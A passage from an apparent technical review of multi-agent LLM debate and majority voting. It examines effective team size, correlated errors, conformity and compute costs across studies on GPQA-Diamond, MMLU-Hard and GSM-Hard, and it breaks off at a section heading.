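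The shared window is the appropriate measure when a model runs on limited hardware or an application has a fixed allowance for all tokens. Voting is the safer choice in both cases, particularly with reasoning models whose full transcripts go to the other agents. Total tokens are a better measure for an operator who processes many questions in large batches, even if the window is large, because reading a token then takes about as much machine time as writing one.

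A user waiting for a single answer may also prefer voting because its samples can run in parallel and finish sooner than debate rounds, which run one after another. The estimate by Wunderlich and colleagues adds up machine time, so it doesn't measure how long the user waits.

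## Do added agents bring new evidence?

Token counts show what another agent costs, but not whether its answer adds anything. Ten agents that always give the same answer are no better than one. Effective team size, which the token-budget theory used, measures this overlap as an equivalent number of independent agents. For *N* agents with an average correlation of *r* between any two of them, it is

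*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey research, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble one another, such as neighbours. Here, each agent scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because shared errors don't cancel out, correlation makes the variance of the team's average score 1 + (*N* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent agents. Dividing *N* by that factor gives the number of independent agents whose average score would have the same variance.

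As the team grows, *N*ₑ approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

| Agents | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 4.41 | 1.24 |
| Ceiling | 5 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the last 27 of 30 agents together add less than a tenth of an independent agent.

### The Ringelmann scaling law

The correlation could itself change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this by setting *r* = *cN*^(−*β*), which gives

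*N*ₑ/*N* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−*β*))

They named the law after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 rope-pulling data showed that people pull less hard, on average, in larger groups. The exponent *β* determines what happens in very large teams:

- If *β* is 0, the correlation stays constant and effective team size has a hard ceiling of 1/*c*.
- If *β* is between 0 and 1, effective team size keeps growing, but only as *N*^*β*/*c*. With *c* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.25, going from 30 agents to 300 raises it from about 6 to 12.
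- If *β* is 1 or more, effective team size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

The core experiments used teams of 1 to 30 Qwen2.5-7B agents over three rounds, and the researchers repeated them with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. The agents answered alone in the first round and revised their answers in the next two, under one of three conditions. In debate, each agent read all the others' answers. In self-correction, it read only its own previous answer, formatted as if a peer had written it. In the noise condition, it read answers to other questions, matched in length to the debate answers. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, 724 difficult MMLU questions (MMLU-Hard) and 1,017 arithmetic word problems with free-form answers (GSM-Hard).

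Bertalanič and Fortuna measured effective team size as 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the team's final answers in bits. This equals 1 if all the agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and *N* if all *N* agents give different answers. The measure in effect counts distinct answers, so it can't exceed 4 on a four-option question, even if the agents guess at random. A hard ceiling on GPQA-Diamond was therefore inevitable, and the informative result is how low it is.

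The law fits the data closely and can be estimated from small teams. When fitted to teams of 2, 3 and 5 Qwen agents, it predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%, compared with 8.3% for a simpler formula with constant correlation. On GPQA-Diamond, where *β* is practically zero, the second parameter makes almost no difference.

### Thirty agents on GPQA-Diamond

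The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA-Diamond. The last three columns are for teams of 30 after the final round.

| Condition | *c* | Ceiling, 1/*c* | Effective team size | Unanimous | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 76% | 48% |
| Self-correction | 0.78 | 1.3 | 1.29 | 57% | 35% |
| Noise | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.76 | 24% | 11% |

By this measure, thirty debating agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The thirty agents scored 31.8% and a single agent scored 30.3%, a difference of three questions.

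Most of this agreement existed before the debate. The independent first-round answers have a *c* of 0.86, slightly higher than after the debate. Much of this is probably due to the prompt, which required the agents to answer before giving their reasoning. At a temperature of 0.4, the samples could then differ only in one slightly random choice of letter. Samples that reason before answering have more chances to diverge, so the figure of 1.2 is a poor guide to self-consistency as people normally use it.

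With larger models, the effective size was even closer to 1. Thirty debating agents running on Qwen2.5-32B had an effective size of 1.03 on GPQA-Diamond, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite reached 1.10. On MMLU-Hard, five debating copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode had an effective size of 1.02.

Some of that agreement occurs because the agents are right. Qwen3-8B scored 87.2% on MMLU-Hard by itself, and two agents with that accuracy on every question would agree at least 76% of the time even if their errors were independent. A low effective team size can therefore mean that the agents make the same mistakes or that they make few mistakes.

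### The noise control

On GSM-Hard, a team can give many different wrong answers because an answer can be any number. Thirty agents had an effective size of 6.4 in the noise condition and 6.1 in self-correction, but only 1.8 in debate. Accuracy rose from 10.0% for a single agent to 28.2% with self-correction and 26.4% with debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain people usually credit to debate comes from answering again, not from anything the peers wrote.

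The comparison between debate and self-correction supports this for Qwen2.5-7B, since their accuracies are within two points of each other on all three tests. The noise control adds less support. It matches self-correction in the variety of answers, except on GPQA-Diamond, but similar variety doesn't imply similar accuracy. The gain on GSM-Hard may also be unusually large because the prompt has the model answer before reasoning in the first round, so the second round is its first chance to base an answer on reasoning.

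### Why independent samples agree

Bertalanič and Fortuna use "correlation" in two senses. They write that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction, so 30 samples count as 30 agents, but their fit on GPQA-Diamond caps independent samples at the equivalent of about 1.2 agents.

Take a single question that a model gets right 90% of the time. If the first sample is right, the chance that the second is right is still 90%, so the samples are independent. Now draw a question at random from a whole test. If the first sample is right, the question is probably one the model finds easy, so the second sample is probably right too. The same questions are hard every time, and this makes the samples correlated across the test. If *p* is the model's chance of being right on a question, the correlation is

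*r* = (variance of *p* across questions) / ( *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) )

where *p̄* is the average of *p*. If *p* is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, *r* is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If *p* is 0.5 on every question, *r* is zero.

Drawing more samples doesn't change *p*, so this correlation stays the same. Independent samples from one model are therefore capped at 1/*r* on this scale, even though no agent influences another.

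Debate can add a second kind of correlation, because agents that read one another's answers may copy them. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to isolate it by adjusting for each question's difficulty in the first round. On GPQA-Diamond, the remaining correlation was 0.50 for debate, −0.15 for self-correction and −0.23 for noise. Self-correcting agents never see one another's answers, so their true figure must be zero, and the −0.15 shows that the adjustment is rough. But the gap between debate and the other two is large enough to suggest copying.

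### What the ceiling means for a vote

Voting may still help when effective team size has a ceiling of 1.2. Effective team size measures how precisely the team's average score reflects the model's average accuracy, whereas the result of a vote depends on which answer is most common on each question. Two tests with two-choice questions show the difference.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 100% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 90% on four fifths of the questions, 40% on the rest |
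| Accuracy of one sample | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling on effective team size | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy of an unlimited vote | 100% | 80% |

The model has the same accuracy, correlation and ceiling on both tests, but voting fixes every error on Test A and doesn't improve accuracy on Test B.

Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate voting accuracy with the approximation

Φ( (*p̄* − ½) / √( *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*N*ₑ ) )

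where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an unlimited vote, this gives 93.3% on both tests, which is wrong in both cases. They acknowledge that the formula ignores differences in difficulty between questions. It did predict 33.1% for 30 debating agents on GPQA-Diamond, close to the observed 31.8%, but accuracy there barely changed with team size, so a guess of "no change" would have done as well.

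A low effective team size limits how many results a vote can change. After the debate, all 30 Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer on 48% of the questions, so no method of choosing among their final answers could have scored above 52%. The gains in Komiyama and colleagues' experiments suggest that a vote can change more results when models reason before answering.

### More peers or more rounds

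The same paper includes a theory of how agreement builds up during a debate. Suppose that agents who hold the team's most common answer never change it. Every other agent reads *k* peers per round and has a probability *a* of adopting the common answer each time it reads a peer who holds it. When most agents already agree, an agent outside the majority keeps its own answer for a round with probability of about (1 − *a*)^*k*. If *r*₀ is the initial rate of agreement, then after *t* rounds of reading it is roughly

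*r*ₜ = 1 − (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *a*)^(*kt*)

The number of peers, *k*, and the number of rounds, *t*, appear only as the product *kt*, so reading four peers in each of three rounds should produce the same agreement as reading two peers in each of six rounds.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this prediction with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. When the number of peers multiplied by the number of rounds was 12, agreement rates varied by at most 0.04 across combinations on GSM-Hard and 0.015 on MMLU-Hard. When the product was 4, they varied by up to 0.13 on MMLU-Hard, mainly because reading four peers in a single round produced much more agreement than spreading them over more rounds. On GSM-Hard, the differences were also about three times as large on questions where the agents disagreed most at first, so the prediction is least reliable on those questions.

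Where the prediction holds, it favours short debates. Each agent reads 12 answers under both schedules in the example, but writes six revisions under the longer one instead of three. The theory keeps the number of agents fixed and predicts agreement, not accuracy, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that extra agents help more than extra rounds.

### Votes in layers

With thousands of agents, no single model could read every answer, so the team might have to vote in layers. Small groups take a majority vote and pass the result to the next layer, where those results are grouped and majority votes are taken again. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when this succeeds on two-choice questions.

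Define an agent's edge as its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. When the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by

*γ* × ( *r* + (1 − *r*)*m* )

where *m* is the factor by which a group of independent voters would multiply the edge, which is 1.5 for groups of three. The reliability of messages between layers, *γ*, is 1 minus twice the chance that the receiver misreads a vote. If the whole expression is above 1, the edge grows from layer to layer and then levels off. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero, and a deep enough hierarchy does no better than guessing.

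Correlation makes the system less tolerant of misread votes. In groups of three with a correlation (*r*) of 0.2, layers amplify the edge as long as receivers misread fewer than 14% of votes. When *r* is 0.8, the limit is 4.5%.

Passing this threshold isn't enough to justify adding agents, because a single agent might improve more with the same compute. If receivers misread nothing, doubling the number of agents multiplies a small edge by 1.24 when *r* is 0.2, but only by 1.06 when *r* is 0.8. When *r* is 0.8, a single agent would be the better use of compute if doubling its compute raised its edge by more than 6%.

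Liu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated votes, not on language models. The layers also amplify a negative edge, so they make the team more reliably wrong on questions that the model usually gets wrong. A team of 30 agents with short answers doesn't need layers, since the paper proves that the best decision rule with access to every answer is at least as good as any hierarchy.

### Mixing models

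If copies of one model share their errors, one remedy is to combine different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna formed teams with equal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B agents. On GPQA-Diamond, *c* fell from 0.81 for Qwen alone to 0.56 for the mixed team, which raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.8. They consider mixing models the only change in their experiments that usefully raised the ceiling.

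Qwen is a flattering baseline, though, because its copies agree more than those of the other two models.

| Debating team on GPQA-Diamond | *c* | Effective size with 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| All three mixed | 0.56 | 1.27 |

The mixed team's value of *c* is about the same as Llama's or Ministral's alone, and 30 Ministral agents kept more variety than the mixed team did. By the end of the debate, agents from different model families agreed 85% of the time, almost as often as agents from the same family (88%). The mixed team was also no more accurate than Qwen alone (30.3% against 31.8%).

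Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested mixtures of larger models. They first compared five multi-agent methods, including AgentVerse and Du and colleagues' debate, with a single chain of thought, using four models on nine tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each multi-agent method used about six calls. Each was significantly better than chain of thought in at most 20% of its 36 comparisons.

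They then introduced Heter-MAD, a small change that works with any of these methods. Each agent response comes from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random with equal probability. All five methods improved, but each gain is reported as a percentage of the average score of the two single-model versions. If mixing did nothing more than switch between the models, a mixed team would score about that average, so beating it suggests that the models complement each other.

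Someone choosing a system would compare a mixed-model system with the better model on its own. Across nine tests, AgentVerse averaged 74.0% with mixed models and 75.7% using only GPT-4o-mini, while a single chain of thought from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0%. None of the tests was GPQA.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. The paper counts "effective channels", meaning sources of evidence that don't repeat one another. If each new channel has a probability *a* of revealing evidence the team still lacks, *K* channels leave at most (1 − *a*)^*K* of the initial uncertainty about the answer. This limit can be lower for a diverse team, but that doesn't ensure the team will perform better. The paper's main chart compares a mixture of three small models with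 the average of the three, so it doesn't show whether the mixture beats the best one.

Their experiment on personas is more informative because it changes only the personas and keeps the same pool of models. Voting among agents with different personas scored higher than voting among agents with the same persona in all ten comparisons, which covered five team sizes on GSM8K and on ARC's multiple-choice science questions. The leads ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points, or one to eight questions, since the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 126. This is some evidence that the expert descriptions in a recruited-agent pipeline improve accuracy, at least on tests easier than GPQA.

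### Weak members

A model that makes different mistakes may also make more of them. Suppose a model is right on 70% of two-choice questions, and two other models are added for a majority vote. If all three make independent errors, the added models must each be right more than 60.4% of the time to improve on the first model alone. If they only guess, the team's accuracy falls to 60%, below the 70% that three identical copies of the first model would score.

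*M3MAD-Bench* compares mixed teams with both the best and the worst single-model teams. It uses three agents drawn from a pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and averages accuracy over MATH, MMLU and a set of medical questions.

| Form of debate | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Adversarial debate | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
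| Debate with varied reasoning methods | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |

Every mixed team did better than the midpoint between the worst and best teams, but none beat the best. These results make mixing a reasonable hedge only for someone who doesn't know which model suits the task.

The drop can be much larger when the models differ greatly in ability, as when Wunderlich and colleagues had a 70B model combine the answers of 8B models. The most encouraging result for mixing on GPQA-Diamond remains Komiyama and colleagues' weighted vote among five models of similar strength.

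## Does reading other answers make an agent more accurate?

Mixing models changes the answers a team starts with. The effect of the debate itself depends on how the agents respond to the answers they read. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that reading other answers does not change an agent's average accuracy, so nearly all the benefit of a debate comes from the vote.

### The argument

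The argument has three premises:

1. Each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight. Its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
2. The agents all start with the same weights, because they are copies of one model.
3. In each round, an agent reads every answer from the previous round, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that chose it.

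The third premise is the standard Bayesian way to learn from counts. Let *A* be an agent's total weight and *p* the correct answer's share of it. On average, *np* of the *n* agents answer correctly, so the correct answer's new share is on average

(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

Suppose a question has four options with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. Each of five agents has a 40% chance of being right. After they read one another's answers, each agent's chance depends on how many of them were right the first time.

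| Right answers among the five | Probability | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The values in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 40%. The same holds in every later round, so the agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Beliefs can still move far towards a right or wrong answer in a single debate, so the agents can come to agree strongly without becoming more accurate on average.

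### From one agent to the vote

The theorem is about one agent's accuracy, but a debate usually ends in a vote. When agents read the same answers, their errors overlap more, which affects the vote even if each agent is as accurate as before.

Under the theory, debate makes a vote slightly less accurate on questions the model usually gets right and slightly more accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-choice question, a vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of reading, the vote is right 67.5% of the time if each agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one. With weights of only 0.6 and 0.4, new answers sway the agents much more, and the vote is right 64.6% of the time. If each agent instead has a 40% chance of being right, with starting weights of 4 and 6, reading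 raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 32.5%.

Choi and colleagues also derive a minimum accuracy for votes among many agents. When a question has four options and the correct answer has a 20-point lead over the next one, this minimum applies only to teams of more than 100 agents, so it can't explain the results of five-agent teams.

### Five agents on seven tests

In the main experiment, five agents answered independently and then revised for two, three or five rounds. Depending on the setting, the agents read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or worked through a central agent that combined them. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The debate column gives the setting with the best average, in which agents read everyone's answers and revised twice.

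| Test | Single answer | Debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| MMLU formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
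| Average | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

The vote leads with Qwen only because of the arithmetic test. Without that test, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote averages 72.4% and the best debate 69.9%, and leaving out arithmetic narrows the gap only to 2.3 points. The vote also used far less compute, since it needed five answers while a debate with two revisions needed fifteen. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, the vote and the best debate were within about a point of each other.

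None of these tests is GPQA. The closest is professional medicine, where Qwen's debate got three more of the 272 questions right than the vote did, and Llama's best debate got five fewer right than the vote.

The way final answers are extracted can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when they used the answer-extraction code from Du and colleagues' original debate study. When they told agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from extraction errors.

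### Where real debates depart from the theory

Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds of debate, but their plot starts after the agents have read one another's answers once, so it leaves out the first change. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the average debating agent scored 54.0% after the first exchange. On GSM8K, the average dropped from 87.1% to 77.4%. Accuracy on formal logic also fell, from 49.4% in the first debate round to 40.5% in the fifth.

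Counting answers can't explain a 27-point drop on a test where most of the answers the agents read were right. The 512-token limit on responses may have contributed, because an agent that discusses five solutions has fewer tokens left for its own calculations. On the other tests, the first exchange changed Qwen's average by less than two points. The theory therefore describes some debates fairly well, but in others, reading other answers makes agents much less accurate.

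The theory also leaves out the agents' reasoning, although a correct argument may be more persuasive than a wrong one. In the four-option example, if each right answer had 1.5 times the weight of a wrong one, the average chance of being right would rise from 40% to 43.5% in one round. If wrong answers had the extra weight instead, it would fall to 36.6%.

Later papers extend the theory in this direction. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique", in which each agent adjusts its weights based on its own assessment of the discussion. Average accuracy rises if that critique tends to favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that accuracy also rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues'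 result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions, including that a correct answer is present at the start.

These theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read. Experiments are needed to determine which theory applies to a given model.

### Counting the changes

Reading other answers makes agents more accurate on average if more of their answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If the two kinds of change are equally common, average accuracy stays the same. Even if average accuracy improves, debate may not be more accurate than a vote.

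Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a two-choice question, and each then copies the majority without reading any arguments. On average, 14.7% of agents change from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. Average accuracy rises to 78.4%, the same as a majority vote on the first answers. Copying alone could therefore produce a two-to-one ratio of corrections to new errors, as in the study of 23 small models. To beat the vote, agents must choose a right answer that only a minority gave.

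*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes GPQA-Diamond among its tests. Wrong-to-right changes were at least as common as right-to-wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and test, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Agents also often changed their answers when asked to reconsider without any influence from peers. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers this way and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Counting every change during a debate therefore overstates the effect of reading other answers.

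Other studies found more harm. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), ordinary debate on MMLU changed 14.9% of answers from right to wrong and only 6.1% from wrong to right, a net loss of almost nine points. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a single model with a debating panel on judging whether a text is supported by its source. Where the two disagreed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

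*SLMJury* (2026) used debates among three copies of Qwen3-4B to judge answers. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed a correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases, but accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%. When a lone correct agent switches to agree with two wrong ones, the result doesn't change, because a majority vote before the debate would also have been wrong.

Stronger models change their answers less often, at least in the mathematics debates of *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026). They may also be better at judging other answers. In *When Debate Helps*, debate gave Qwen3-4B a lasting advantage over a vote but did little for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper attributes the advantage to correct minority answers that the agents can verify.

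Debate needs agents that respond mainly to strong arguments, but none of these counts separates the influence of a good argument from that of a majority. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) proposes doing so by comparing how often an agent revises its answer with and without social pressure, and after strong and weak arguments.

### Debating teams and isolated teams

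*The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, compares debate with self-correction in teams of ten agents over three rounds. Their work on effective team size also compares the two methods. The self-correcting agents work in isolation, but both teams end with a vote, so the self-correcting team combines self-refinement with voting.

The last two columns below show how often a debating agent abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

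| Test and model | Single | Debate | Isolated | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
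| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

The isolated team scored higher in all six cases, while debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the lower figure is 2.1 in the abstract). Neither difference with Llama was statistically significant. The six-point gap with Qwen on MMLU-Hard is also less certain than it appears, because the significance test pools three runs on the same 100 questions, and debate led 61.7% to 60.0% at a higher temperature.

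Debate left the average accuracy of Qwen's individual agents on MMLU-Hard almost unchanged, as Choi and colleagues' theory predicts. It corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and changed 12.9% of right ones to wrong. Because about 60% of the agents' answers were right, roughly 7.6% of all answers improved and 7.7% got worse. The same calculation gives a small net loss for the other two models on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna compare the two rates without adjusting for their different bases, so they describe Qwen's debates as constructive for individual agents and blame the vote for the team's low score.

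Debate most clearly reduced accuracy for Ministral on GSM-Hard. In 100 cases where the isolated team was right and the debating team was wrong, at least one debating agent had the right answer in the first round in 96, and a majority had it in 56. Unreadable outputs were very rare on GSM-Hard, so they don't explain the result. On MMLU-Hard, however, an initial limit of 350 tokens left 82% of Ministral's final debate answers unreadable, and raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3.

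### Agreement and discarded answers

The paper measures conformity as the share of agents whose answer matches the most common peer answer from the previous round. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard this is 85.5%, but that includes agents that held the answer all along, and 87.2% of the agents agreed before the debate began. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many agents switched to their peers' answer. The rise in agreement on GSM-Hard is better evidence of conformity. Agreement there went from 58.4% in the first round to 83.5% after debate, compared with 73.0% in the isolated team.

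The paper also reports an "oracle gap", the difference between coverage and the team's accuracy. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one debating agent was right on 53.0% of the problems but the team was right on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. A large gap doesn't show that debate is at fault. In the other five cases, the isolated team had the larger gap because its coverage was higher. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, coverage was 87.7% in isolation but 74.3% after debate, because debate removed right answers before the vote.

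A single agent did surprisingly well when its prompt asked it to work carefully and check each option. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent with this prompt scored 66.7% using 619 tokens. It matched the isolated team, which used 6,170 tokens, and scored higher than the debate, which used 17,401. But on GSM-Hard, the same approach scored 43.5%, well below both teams.

Preliminary tests of larger models and reasoning models gave mixed results. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% in isolation. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 90% with debate, 87% in isolation and 86% with a vote on the first answers. In both revision rounds, it changed wrong answers to right ones about five times as often as the reverse. A lead of three or four questions out of 100 could be chance, but the result is what one would expect from agents that can judge arguments. On GSM-Hard, Qwen3-8B,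 also in reasoning mode, scored 72.0% with debate and 73.6% in isolation.

### Small models on GPQA

In *SLM-MUX*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that discussion makes small models amplify one another's errors. They tested teams of Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B. They almost certainly used GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, because their GPQA scores match whole numbers of questions out of 198.

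| Method | GPQA score | Right, of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-agents | 33.3% | 66 |
| Verification by other agents | 35.3% | 70 |
| Debate | 36.8% | 73 |
| Best single model | 38.9% | 77 |
| Vote over samples from the best model | 42.4% | 84 |

Debate got four fewer questions right than the best single model, a difference well within chance. The three models score 23.7%, 31.9% and 38.8% alone, and debate beat their average of 31.5%. The result is good evidence against adding weak models to a stronger one, but it doesn't show that debate makes the average small model worse. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the discussion methods generally beat the best single model by up to two points.

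Wang and colleagues propose a method in which the models don't discuss their answers. Each model answers several times, and the method returns the most frequent answer from the model whose samples agree most. If models tie, it uses the one with the better record on practice questions. With the same three models, it scored 42.1%, about the same as the vote over Gemma's samples. With a better-chosen pair, Gemma and Mistral Small 24B, it scored 49.5%, compared with 45.1% for the better of the two alone. Adding a third model lowered accuracy on GPQA.

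*M3MAD-Bench* also used GPQA, apparently the main set of 448 questions, to compare a vote over five samples with a six-answer debate in the style of Du and colleagues.

| Model | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 29.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 38.1% |

On GPQA, the vote beat debate with all five models, by an average of 2.2 points. Debate beat the vote with all five models on MedQA, and with four of the five on average across all seven text-only tests. GPQA's tempting wrong options may make it harder for an agent to tell which of two arguments is right. But the vote's leads on GPQA are small, and all five comparisons use the same questions.

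### What failed debates have in common

*M3MAD-Bench* examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate but the final step missed it. In the remaining 18, either a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion broke down through repetition or loss of format. A vote on the agents' first answers might well have failed too in the 65 debates with reinforced assumptions.

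Wang and colleagues had one language model analyse 242 failed debates and a second label the causes. The second model labelled 144 of the failures (59.5%) as groupthink. The first model's prompt included a specific question about groupthink, which may have raised that number. Agents also converge in successful debates, often on the right answer, but neither study applied its categories to those debates. The labels therefore can't show that convergence causes failure.

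### Designs that favour correct changes

Choi and colleagues tried to make agents more likely to revise towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that matches the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In another, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. With Qwen2.5-7B and two revisions, these changes raised debate's average across the seven tests from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still below the 76.9% from a plain vote on the first answers. Both designs pull agents towards the majority, so they mostly reproduce the vote's result and would make a popular wrong answer harder to correct.

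A third version used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it. It averaged up to 83.6%, but each agent had repeated chances to find the right answer and could not then abandon it, so the score is closer to coverage than to what a real debate could achieve.

Telling agents to value correctness doesn't seem to help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) promised agents a reward for each right answer, but this did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these changes became more common.

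Using confidence is more promising in theory, but the confidence small models report is unreliable. In the first round of the GSM-Hard experiment in *The Cost of Consensus*, 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence scores were 100 out of 100, depending on the model. The correlation between confidence and correctness was at most 0.17. Debate also narrowed the already small difference in confidence between right and wrong agents.

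Other designs change the team or train the agents. *HCP-MAD*, which combines different models, changed 6.4% of MMLU answers from wrong to right and only 1.1% from right to wrong. It corrected about as many answers as ordinary debate, so its advantage came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* trains a model to critique other answers in a way that favours the correct one. Its experiments separate the effect of this training from that of majority voting and show better results over several rounds of debate.

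## Does more compute keep helping on hard science questions?

Agents that read one another's answers can abandon right answers as well as correct wrong ones, so a larger team could use more compute and score lower. The steepest such decline on GPQA-Diamond is in *SKIMIX* (Luo, 2026), which gives each agent a different set of skills, such as planning, writing code or searching the web. The agents answer for up to three rounds, reading all the previous round's answers before each new one, and then vote. Luo ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2 and compared it with one agent revising its own answer over three rounds.

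| Test | One answer | One agent revising | 3 agents | 5 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME | 0.0% | 40.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH-500 | 16.0% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% | not tested |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 51.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | not tested |
| BBH | 10.4% | 50.7% | 59.7% | 62.7% | not tested |

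Luo concludes that teams help on open-ended mathematics and tend to hurt on multiple-choice questions, where different lines of reasoning produce conflicting signals. The table only partly supports this, since five agents beat the single agent by 12 points on BBH, which Luo counts as multiple choice.

### Reasons to doubt the decline

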